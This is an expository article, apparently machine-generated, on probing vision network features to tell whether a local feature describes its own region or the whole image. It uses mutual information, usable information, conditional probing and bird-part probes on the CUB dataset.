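# Measuring how much an image feature tells about one region and how much about the whole image

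## Features, regions, probes and annotations

A computer vision network takes in an image as a grid of pixels and computes vectors of numbers from it, which researchers call features. A local feature is a vector for one position in a grid across the image. A global feature is a single vector for the whole image. People use both for tasks the network wasn't trained on, such as naming the species of a bird, tracing the outline of a car or answering a question about the cup on the left. For many of these tasks, it matters whether the vector at a position describes what is there.

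Researchers usually check what features contain with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the features alone and then score against hand-made labels. If a probe can pick out beaks from local features, the features presumably contain information about beaks. But objects and parts in a photograph tend to occur together, so a probe may get a label right from evidence elsewhere in the image. Birds of one species, for example, share a beak, a tail and often a kind of background.

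### How networks produce local and global features

A convolutional network is a stack of layers. Each layer slides a small window of weights (the kernel, often 3 by 3) across the output of the layer below, multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the products. Each kernel yields one number per position, so a layer with 384 kernels yields a list of 384 numbers at each position, which is the local feature there. Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019) used such a network in *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*. Its third layer turns a photograph into a grid of 27 by 27 positions with 384 numbers at each, and its last layer produces one global feature of 1,024 numbers for the whole image. ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, get their global feature by averaging the final grid over all positions.

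A vision transformer produces its grid differently. In the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the network cuts the image into equal squares, flattens the pixel values of each square into a list, and multiplies the list by a learned matrix. It then adds a learned vector specific to the square's place in the sequence, since nothing else in the input marks where the square came from. This gives one patch token per square. The network also puts an extra vector at the start of the sequence, the summary token (usually "CLS", for classification), which corresponds to no square. All these tokens then pass through a dozen or more layers, each of which first mixes the tokens with one another through self-attention and then transforms each token separately. After the last layer, the patch tokens serve as local features and the summary token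 serves as the global feature, from which the network's classifier predicts a label.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) probes SigLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with text. The encoder takes images of 384 × 384 pixels and divides them into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Each side of the image fits 27 whole patches, with six pixels left over, so there are 27 × 27 = 729 patch tokens. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the same number for this image and patch size, and 256 for images of 224 × 224 pixels, which divide evenly. Each SigLIP token has 1,152 numbers, while its patch has only 588 (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), so a token has room for a good deal of information besides the contents of its own patch.

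SigLIP models compute a summary vector from the final patch tokens instead of using a summary token. They do this by attention pooling, which is roughly a weighted average where the model learns how to weight the tokens. Researchers who want a simpler global feature take the plain average of all 729 patch tokens.

### Why position does not settle content

The name "local feature" says where a vector sits in the grid and guarantees nothing about what the vector holds. For a convolutional network, the place to start is the receptive field, the set of pixels that can influence a given feature. After a single 3 by 3 layer it is 3 pixels across. Every further layer widens it, and a layer that moves its kernel in steps of two or more pixels (its stride) makes all the layers above it widen the field faster. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width for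 a network with a single path from input to output:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the kernel size of layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. Three 3 by 3 layers with stride one give a receptive field of 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first two layers have stride two instead, the sum becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. Neighbouring features are then 4 pixels apart on the image, so their 15-pixel fields overlap by 11 pixels. In deeper networks the field soon covers much of the image. Late in one of the networks that Sylvain and colleagues used, a feature has a receptive field of 65 pixels out of 128, and the last pooling step raises that to 85.

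Pixels within a feature's theoretical receptive field do not all influence it equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the feature with respect to that pixel. They showed that in a simplified stack of $n$ layers, influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, because central pixels reach the feature along more paths than pixels near the edge. The effective receptive field, the region with substantial influence, grows only with the square root of $n$, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to $n$. The proof relies on assumptions that trained networks satisfy only roughly, and Luo and colleagues also report that the effective field can start small and grow during training. The theoretical field therefore rules out influence from pixels outside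 it but does not determine how much influence the pixels inside it have.

In a vision transformer even that limit disappears at the first layer. Self-attention adds to each token a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the image, so material from the beak can enter the token over the tail straight away. Each layer has several attention heads, parallel units with their own sets of weights. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) computed the average distance between a token and the places its mixture comes from, over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers some heads drew on close neighbours and others on the whole image, while in the highest layers all of them ranged widely. This pattern depends on how the network is trained. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained to fill in hidden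 parts of images still have a mix of short-range and long-range heads in their late layers. The architecture also helps preserve what a token held at the start, because each layer adds its mixture to the token's previous value instead of overwriting it, which leaves the original content a direct path to the end.

A feature can fail to be local even when it uses no pixels from outside its region. Sylvain and colleagues loosely define a local representation as one with information specific to its patch, and they point out that a feature with a small receptive field might still hold only the object's class or colour. For example, if a bird is yellow all over, a feature whose receptive field lies entirely within the wing can encode "yellow", which is equally true of the tail and belly. If the wing has a barred pattern that occurs in only one species, a vector that depends on the wing alone is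 enough to identify the species, and therefore to predict nearly everything else about the bird's appearance. In information theory terms, the wing and the tail share information regardless of which pixels the network used.

### How a probe works

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear classifier probe to study the middle layers of a network. They found that classes become easier to separate with a linear rule as the layers get deeper.

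Suppose a researcher wants to know whether SigLIP's patch tokens hold the colour of a bird's beak, with ten colours to choose from. The procedure goes like this:

1. She freezes the network, so that none of its weights change from here on.
2. She runs every labelled image through it and stores the features.
3. She picks a readout, the rule that turns 729 tokens into the one vector that the probe receives. It might be the token at a chosen position, the average over all tokens, the average over those that overlap an annotated region, or a weighted average whose weights the probe's training also sets.
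4. She trains the classifier on one set of images. A linear probe computes $Wx + b$ from the vector $x$, which gives one score per colour, and answers with the highest. For 1,152 numbers and ten colours that makes 11,530 adjustable values, against some 400 million in the network.
5. She scores the probe on images that played no part in the training or in the choice of settings.

The last step is easy to get wrong with local features. Patches from one photograph resemble each other, so if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can score higher because it was trained on patches from the same photograph. All the patches from a photograph therefore have to go in the same set. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked two questions about the same photograph, and kept the images in their training, validation and test sets disjoint. Raghu and colleagues fitted probes to ten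 images per class from the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tuned the settings on a held-out portion of the training set and tested on separate images.

Probes are kept small because a large enough classifier could learn to recognise beaks from raw pixels, so its success would not be evidence about the features. A linear probe can do little more than compute a weighted sum of the features it is given. Its failure is ambiguous, however, because the information may be present in a form that a linear rule cannot use. Michalkiewicz and colleagues use a probe with one hidden layer for their main results and also report results from linear probes.

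Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. Recall is the share of true cases (for example, positions that show a beak) that the probe detects. Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and F1 combines it with recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Cross-entropy is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it the most.

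The choice of score matters a lot when the target is rare. Suppose a beak covers 6 of the 729 positions. A probe that predicts "no beak" everywhere is right at 723 of them, so its accuracy is 99.2%, but its recall and F1 are zero. Another probe that marks ten positions, including four of the six beak positions, has a slightly lower accuracy of 98.9%, but its recall is 67% and its F1 is 0.5.

### What the human labels attach to

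A part annotation gives the position of one part of an object. In the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, annotators marked the positions of 15 parts, such as the beak, tail and belly, and noted whether each was visible. These labels only barely describe regions, because each position is a point rather than an outline. Anyone using them has to decide how much of the grid around the point belongs to the part.

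A segmentation mask gives a region's outline because it assigns each pixel to an object, a part or the background. Walmer and colleagues use masks from the PartImageNet collection for parts and from COCO for whole objects. Masks also annotate individual regions, but a mask that marks a beak doesn't record its colour. Researchers must still decide how to treat the edges, where one 14-pixel patch may contain some beak and some sky. Michalkiewicz and colleagues have the same problem with their target regions, and they include a token if its patch overlaps the region at all.

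An attribute annotation names a property of a class, an image or a region. CUB has 312 attributes for visual traits such as wing colour. Animals with Attributes 2, a collection with 50 kinds of animal, has 85, including some that a photograph may not show, such as whether the animal can swim. In the SUN Attribute collection of scenes, each image has its own labels, but Sylvain and colleagues average them over each class and note that the averages are less likely to match what is in a given picture. For regions, Michalkiewicz and colleagues use boxes around objects from the Visual Genome collection, with a colour for each object. They warn that both the boxes and the colours are noisy, and many objects have more than one colour.

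Whether labels are assigned per class or per image limits what a probe can show. A per-class label is the same for every image of a species, so a bird from a yellow-beaked species is labelled "yellow beak" even when its head is tucked under its wing. A probe that recognises species perfectly will get all such labels right, even with no evidence about beaks.

### Beak colour from a tail feature

Suppose we train a probe to predict the colour of a bird's beak from the local feature over its tail. On held-out photographs, the probe is right clearly more often than the one time in ten expected from guessing. This raises the question of what information the tail feature contains.

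A probe that predicts a bird's beak colour from a feature at the tail may be using information about the beak itself. The receptive field of a late convolutional feature can stretch from tail to head, and attention can bring the colour across at any layer of a transformer. But the feature might instead encode the species, which the tail's shape and markings reveal, and the probe may have learned which species have yellow beaks. Or the feature might encode the tail's colour, if yellow tails and yellow beaks tend to occur together in the collection. The background could also be enough, since open water makes a gull more likely than a finch. If the labels are assigned per class, the probe may in effect be predicting species. Some of the birds may have been preening, with the beak inside the patch annotated as tail. And if most beaks in the collection are black, a probe that always predicts "black"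 will also beat a one-in-ten guess.

The score on held-out photographs is compatible with all of these, and more than one can be true at once. A single token can hold some information about the beak's own colour as well as the species.

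## What it means to carry information about a region

Information theory can express the difference between a tail feature that records beak colour and one that only helps to guess it. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. If $Y$ takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Ten equally common beak colours have an entropy of 3.32 bits. If 90% of beaks are black and 10% yellow, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because "black" is usually the right guess. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Z$. Mutual information is the reduction from one to the other:

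$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

It is the same in both directions, and it is zero only if $Z$ and $Y$ are independent. Conditional mutual information measures the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable $W$:

$$I(Z;Y \mid W) = H(Y \mid W) - H(Y \mid W, Z)$$

### A region and its context

Call the image $X$, the pixels in some region $R$, and the remaining pixels, its context, $C$. The information that a feature $Z$ has about the whole image then splits into two terms, by what is known as the chain rule:

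$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;R) + I(Z;C \mid R)$$

The region information $I(Z;R)$ is everything that $Z$ reveals about the region, directly or indirectly. The other term, $I(Z;C \mid R)$, is what $Z$ reveals about the context once the region is known. The rule also holds with $R$ and $C$ exchanged, so $I(Z;X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;R \mid C)$.

People who call a feature local may have either conditional term in mind. If the feature's receptive field stays inside the region, the network computes $Z$ from the region's pixels alone, so $I(Z;C \mid R)$ is zero. But Sylvain and colleagues wanted information specific to a patch, which is closer to asking for a large $I(Z;R \mid C)$, where the feature contains information about the region that the rest of the image doesn't. The feature for the all-yellow bird's wing meets the first condition but not the second.

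In photographs, $I(Z;R)$ and $I(Z;C)$ can add up to more than $I(Z;X)$, which could not happen if $R$ and $C$ were independent. The region and its context share information because the same light falls on both, outlines and textures cross the boundary, and parts of the same animal can lie on both sides. Handwritten digits show how strong the sharing can be. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga et al., 2019) reports that a linear classifier given only the pixels in the top half of a digit image identified the digit about 85% of the time. Knowing the digit is enough to know roughly what the bottom half looks like. Any feature that encodes the digit therefore has information about both halves, and adding the two amounts counts some of it twice.

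### The beak and the tail in numbers

Suppose that birds differ in only two ways. The beak colour $A$ is black or yellow and the tail pattern $B$ is plain or barred. Each value occurs in half of the birds, and the two attributes agree in 90% of them, in the sense that yellow beaks go with barred tails and black beaks with plain ones. Beak colour on its own has an entropy of 1 bit. For someone who knows the tail, it has

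$$H(A \mid B) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

A feature that records only the tail pattern predicts beak colour with 90% accuracy, and $I(Z;A) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. But $I(Z;A \mid B) = 0$, because the feature adds nothing once the tail pattern is known. A feature that records both attributes has $I(Z;A \mid B) = 0.469$ bits, which is all the uncertainty about beak colour that remains once the tail pattern is known. The table gives the same quantities for a few other features, with the beak as the region and the tail as the context.

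| What the feature records | Best accuracy on beak colour | $I(Z;A)$ | $I(Z;B \mid A)$ | $I(Z;X)$ | $I(Z;A \mid B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail pattern only | 90% | 0.531 | 0.469 | 1 | 0 |
| Beak colour only | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Beak colour, wrong in a random 10% of birds | 90% | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.211 |
| Both attributes | 100% | 1 | 0.469 | 1.469 | 0.469 |
| Only whether beak and tail agree | 50% | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

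The feature that records only the tail and the one that misreads the beak in a tenth of birds have the same accuracy and the same mutual information with beak colour. The score of a probe for beak colour alone therefore can't distinguish them, however good the probe is, but conditioning on the tail does. Adding a feature's information about the beak to its information about the tail counts the shared information twice. The feature that records both attributes has 1 bit about each, but only 1.469 bits about the bird.

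The last row shows how conditional information can mislead. A feature that records only whether the beak and tail agree gives no information about beak colour by itself, but together with the tail colour it determines the beak colour exactly. A positive $I(Z;A \mid B)$ therefore means that the feature adds information about the beak once the tail is known, though it may give none without the tail. Conditioning on $B$ also removes only what $B$ explains. If wing colour predicted beak colour even among birds with the same tail, a feature that recorded only the wing would have a positive value too.

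### What a probe's score shows about mutual information

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs and features, so researchers can't compute $H(Y \mid Z)$ directly. A probe gives an upper bound on it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, set out the argument for language models, and it carries over to images unchanged. Let $q(y \mid z)$ be the probability that the probe gives to label $y$ when it receives feature $z$, and $p(y \mid z)$ the true one. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm splits the true conditional entropy:

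$$H(Y \mid Z) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(y \mid z)]}_{\text{the probe's cross-entropy}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid z)}{q(y \mid z)}\right]}_{\text{the probe's error, never negative}}$$

The second term is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when they match. So the probe's cross-entropy is at least $H(Y \mid Z)$, and

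$$I(Z;Y) \ge H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy}$$

The expectations are over new examples, so the bound holds only for cross-entropy measured on held-out images. With a finite test set, it holds only up to sampling error.

A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a poor probe also lowers the bound. For the feature that records only the tail, a probe that gives its answers a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits, and the bound equals the true value of 0.531 bits. If the probe gives the same answers with a probability of 0.99, it is just as accurate, but its cross-entropy rises to 0.68 bits and the bound drops to 0.32. At 0.9999 the bound is −0.33 bits, although the feature has not changed. Too few training examples or too simple a probe can also lower the bound. In all these cases the bound remains valid but becomes uninformative.

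A worse problem with mutual information is that it can fail to distinguish local features from global ones. Pimentel and colleagues point out that if a network gives every input a different vector, the input can in principle be recovered from the vector, so the vector has exactly as much information about any label as the input had. They apply this even to the vector of a single word, because a language model computes it from the entire sentence. The same reasoning applies to patch tokens in a vision transformer. After the first layer of self-attention, the token over the tail depends on all the pixels. If no two photographs in the collection give it exactly the same 1,152 numbers, it has as much mutual information with beak colour as the photograph does. By this measure, every patch token would contain information about the whole image.

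### Usable information

What people usually want to know is whether a probe of reasonable size can get the beak colour out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this limit into the definition. They start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, a set of models that each take an observation and return a probability for every label. All linear probes on a feature would be one such family. The uncertainty that remains is then the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

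$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f[z](y)]$$

Without the feature, the family's best prediction is the same for every image, with cross-entropy $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$. Usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

The definition requires that the models can ignore their input, for instance by setting weights to zero, so usable information is never negative. If the family of models includes every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

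In the bird example, the amount of information measured depends on the family of probes. Suppose a feature has two numbers, one for the tail pattern and one for whether the beak agrees with it. Together they determine the beak colour, so $I(Z;A)$ is 1 bit. But the second number means yellow with one tail pattern and black with the other, and a weighted sum cannot represent this. The best linear probe therefore gives the second number no weight and gets 0.531 bits, while a probe with one hidden layer can get the full bit.

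Computation can create usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, even though an ordinary reader can use only the decrypted text. For the same reason, a beak's colour can be nearly unusable in raw pixels but easy to read from a middle layer. Asking whether the tail token holds the beak colour also makes sense again, as long as we specify the family of probes when we answer.

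Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate from $N$ examples is close to the true value with high probability. For typical families of limited complexity, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Larger families need more examples because they overfit more easily.

Researchers can also break the total down by example. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this pointwise version, which compares the probability of the correct label with and without the observation. A single example's score can be negative. With the tail-only feature, a bird whose beak agrees with its tail scores $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits, and one whose beak does not scores $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits. The average over all birds is again 0.531. A feature that gives the wrong beak for a random tenth of birds produces the same two scores, but its negative scores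 fall mostly on birds whose beak and tail agree, as most birds' do. So if the negative scores fall mostly on birds with unusual combinations, the probe was probably relying on the usual pairing of beak and tail.

### Information beyond a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show in *Conditional probing* that we can misjudge what a feature adds to a known baseline if we probe each separately and subtract the results. Suppose a feature is blank when a bird's beak agrees with its tail and records the beak colour when it doesn't. It is blank for 90% of birds, so by itself it carries only 0.1 bits about beak colour, while the tail pattern carries 0.531. Subtraction gives −0.431 bits, even though the feature supplies exactly the information that the tail lacks.

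Their remedy is to give the baseline $W$ to both probes. One probe receives $W$ joined to the feature $Z$, and the other receives $W$ joined to a vector of zeros. With cross-entropy as the score, the difference between them estimates the usable information beyond the baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid W) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W, Z)$$

With the tail as the baseline, the mostly blank feature now scores 0.469 bits, which a linear probe can recover, and the tail-only feature scores zero.

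Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on ELMo, a language network with one layer of fixed word vectors and two layers above it that take account of the sentence. Subtracting the word vectors' score from each upper layer's score gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) for the first upper layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word alone would have revealed. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers that take account of the sentence, part-of-speech information beyond the word also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines conditional usable information in the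 same way, as what one representation adds beyond another variable for a given family of predictors.

For birds, the natural baseline is the species, but the result depends on how the species is encoded. If it is a single number from 1 to 200, a linear probe can extract very little from it, and a feature that only encodes the species will seem to add a lot. If it is 200 separate yes-or-no inputs, the probe can learn a colour for each species, so a feature improves the prediction only if it adds information beyond the species. Errors in the baseline labels can also make a feature seem to add information about the region. If annotators sometimes recorded the wrong tail pattern, a feature that encodes the correct pattern will help predict beak colour better than the annotations alone, even if it encodes nothing about the beak.

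### The dispute over probe size

Usable information depends on the family of probes, and researchers disagree about which family to use. Most of the debate was about language models, where the vector for one word in a sentence corresponds to the patch token.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a strong probe might learn the task by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe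 with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was barely better at the real task, at 97.3%, but far better at the control, at 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain probes, didn't consistently raise selectivity.

Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that if a probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on mutual information, the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, so there is no reason to weaken it. They saw no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it, since a probe can only learn from what the representation provides. They also considered memorising a legitimate part of knowing a language. For each language they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings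 and kept the best one. They then compared BERT, a language model whose word vectors depend on the sentence, with fastText, whose vectors don't. BERT's vectors left less uncertainty about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they did 0.13 bits worse. If BERT's vectors identify the word, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, they must carry at least as much information as fastText's, so even a deliberately strong probe had missed some of it. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of fitting probes on limited data, and recommended that future work study how easy information is to extract. Hewitt and colleagues took up the same point in 2021 and concluded that the purpose of probing is not to estimate mutual information.

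Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by the length of a message. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the features but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easier to run, she does the following:

1. She sends a small first batch of labels with no help from the features, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels.
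2. Both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. She uses its predictions to encode the next, larger batch. Each label costs $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave it.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and go on until no labels are left.

If the features make the rule easy to find, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total description length stays short. The other version explicitly counts the description length of the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

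For ELMo's first contextual layer, a probe with two hidden layers had 97.5% accuracy on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random ones. Sending the real labels took 96 kilobits, and sending the random ones took 515. On the layer of fixed word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random labels still needed a longer message (302 kilobits against 173). Voita and Titov also found that message length varied much less than accuracy with the size of the probe. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses probes of this kind. Such probes still depend on a choice of family, as Hewitt and colleagues observe, because penalizing complicated probes requires choosing which ones count as simple.

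Control tasks are harder to interpret than they seem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, even though another test found it the least able to learn a task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The objection is fair because the representation has to supply the word's identity before the probe can look up its label. An equivalent task for birds would give each of CUB's 200 species a random beak colour, and a network that separates the species well would make this task easy. Real labels assigned per class also give each species one fixed colour, so selectivity then only compares the real table of species and colours with a random one.

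*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to cases where position alone may predict the label, a problem image probes share. Its probes predict whether a language model's hidden state will work when patched in, and states from earlier steps work more often. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can still learn how common each label is there but nothing about the individual states. All 50 probes reported for the main layers beat the shuffled control. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so a beak probe on patch tokens could score well by learning where beaks usually appear in the frame, and the same shuffle would reveal this.

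Neither selectivity nor the message test shows whether a feature records the beak or only the tail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong for correlated attributes. With the tail-only feature, a probe has 90% accuracy on real beak colours and about 50% on random ones, because a tail pattern is not enough to look up a random label for each species. Its selectivity is therefore about 40 points, even though the feature records nothing about the beak. The feature would also pass the message test easily, at close to 0.469 bits per bird instead of 1. Both methods guard against a probe whose accuracy comes too much from its own learning and too little from the feature. Here a small probe has found a real regularity in the feature, but that regularity is about tails. Of these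 techniques, only conditioning on the tail addresses this problem.

### Direct estimates between local and global features

It is also possible to estimate mutual information between two features without any labels, for example between the local feature $L$ at one position and the global feature $G$ of the same image. Mutual information equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between matched pairs, where $L$ and $G$ come from the same image, and mixed pairs, where they come from different ones. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality bounds it from below, for any bounded function $T$ that gives a pair a score:

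$$I(L;G) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T(L,G)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed}}\left[e^{T(L,G)}\right]$$

*MINE* (2018) uses a neural network for $T$ and trains it to maximize the right-hand side. The network learns to give high scores to matched pairs and low scores to mixed ones. After ideal training, its score for a pair shows how much more likely that pair is to be matched than mixed. Sylvain and colleagues could therefore use these scores to draw heatmaps. The method is still in use, for instance in *MINERVA* (2025), which selects input variables for prediction tasks.

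Deep InfoMax, a method by Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, trains the vision network itself along with the scoring network. Its local objective is to maximise the average estimated information between the global feature and the local features at all $M \times M$ positions:

$$\max \; \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M^2} \hat{I}(L_i;G)$$

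The global feature has limited capacity, so the objective favours information that all the patches share. Encoding the species, for example, raises every term of this average, while encoding a detail that occurs in only one patch raises a single term. Hjelm and colleagues found that this objective produced better features for classification, but that maximising information about the complete input mattered more for reconstructing the image.

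$I(L;G)$ is a poor measure of region information because it is high both when the global feature preserves the details of each patch and when each local feature encodes what is true of the whole image. If both features encoded only which of 200 equally common species the image shows, they would share 7.6 bits, none of it specific to the patch.

The sample size also limits how large the estimates can be. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method can guarantee a large lower bound from a limited sample unless it makes assumptions about the data. The Donsker–Varadhan bound depends on the average of $e^T$ over mixed pairs, which a few very rare pairs with high scores can dominate. A kind of pair that occurs once in $N$ draws on average has at least a one-in-four chance of being missing from a sample of $N$, so a careful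 estimate has to allow for such pairs and cannot exceed $\ln N$ nats. (A nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits.) For methods in general, they prove that the estimate will stay below $2\ln N + 5$ nats with a probability of at least 96%. With one pair from each of CUB's 11,788 photographs, this limit is about 34 bits, whereas the true value for two detailed features of the same photograph could be in the hundreds. They also found a mistake in MINE's proof that a moderate number of samples is enough.

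MINE's estimates become unstable well before that. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the true information. At 10 nats, reducing the variance to 1 takes at least roughly 22,000 mixed pairs. InfoNCE, a popular alternative, gives steadier estimates, but they cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.85 nats for a batch of 128. Song and Ermon also tested whether estimators obey basic rules, such as that processing a variable cannot add information and that two independent copies of a pair have twice the information of one. None of the estimators they tried passed all the tests on images.

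Later work has refined these methods. Song and Ermon limit the extreme scores, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) gives error bounds for MINE that account for the network's finite size, provided the data meet certain conditions. *Efficient Distribution Matching of Representations via Noise-Injected Deep InfoMax* (2024) replaces the image in the objective with a processed version, because images have too many dimensions for a good estimate. *ML-PWS* (2025), an estimator for experimental time series, computes the bound in a new way, but it is still a special case of Donsker–Varadhan, so McAllester and Stratos's limit applies when it makes no assumptions about the data.

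Tschannen and colleagues' experiments with halved digits suggest that better estimates of mutual information wouldn't be enough. The researchers used invertible networks, so the true mutual information between the features of the top and bottom halves was the same whatever the weights. But during training, both the estimates and the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features rose. They then trained an invertible network to make the digits as hard as possible to classify, and its features were worse for classification than raw pixels, although their mutual information was still at the maximum. Lower-capacity scoring networks gave looser bounds but better features. So the estimates had tracked something about how easily a simple classifier could use the features, which the true mutual information does not measure.

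## Probing for bird parts at their annotated positions

Unlike mutual information between two features, human annotations can show which part of the object a feature describes. If annotators have marked the beak in every photograph, a researcher can train a probe to decide at each grid position whether a beak is there, and count its mistakes. Sylvain and colleagues built such a part-presence probe to measure locality, by which they mean having information specific to a patch. They wanted to know whether locality helps with zero-shot learning, where a network has to recognise classes it had no training images of, given only a list of each class's attributes.

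### The birds and their labels

They ran the probe on the bird photographs of CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues, who describe the dataset in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took the pictures from Flickr, with about 60 for most of the 200 species. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check and label them. Five workers clicked on the 15 parts in each photograph, and the official position of a part is the median of the five clicks. Workers also drew a box around the bird and filled in 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part. Wah and colleagues warn that part and attribute labels contain more errors and more personal judgement than species names do.

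Seven of the 15 parts are on the head and neck: the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and both eyes. The left and right eyes, wings and legs count as separate parts, although a small patch around an eye may not show whether it is the left or right one.

### How the probe works

Most zero-shot systems of the time started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Sylvain and colleagues instead trained small convolutional encoders from scratch, because they wanted to compare training methods without the influence of a second dataset. They trained the encoders on photographs of 150 species and kept the other 50 for the zero-shot test.

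Their basic encoder takes a crop of 112 by 112 pixels and has five convolutional layers, each with 4 by 4 kernels and a stride of two. The local features come from the third layer, which outputs 256 numbers at each position in a 14 by 14 grid. The receptive field of each feature is a square 1 + 3 + 6 + 12 = 22 pixels wide, which covers less than 4% of the crop.

To make the labels, they drew a 10 by 10 pixel square around every worker's click on a visible part, instead of using the median, so the marked area is larger where workers disagreed. This gives 15 yes-or-no maps per photograph, one for each part, which they projected onto the 14 by 14 grid. A position counts as positive for "beak" if the beak lies within the receptive field of the feature there. They trained one linear probe per part on the frozen local features and averaged the F1 scores over parts and positions.

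F1 depends on how common the positives are as well as on how good the features are. Suppose a probe finds 80% of the true positions and wrongly marks 5% of the others. If a part occupies 10% of positions, its F1 is 0.71, but if the part occupies 2%, F1 falls to 0.38. An average F1 over 15 parts therefore mixes the quality of the features with the sizes and visibility of the parts.

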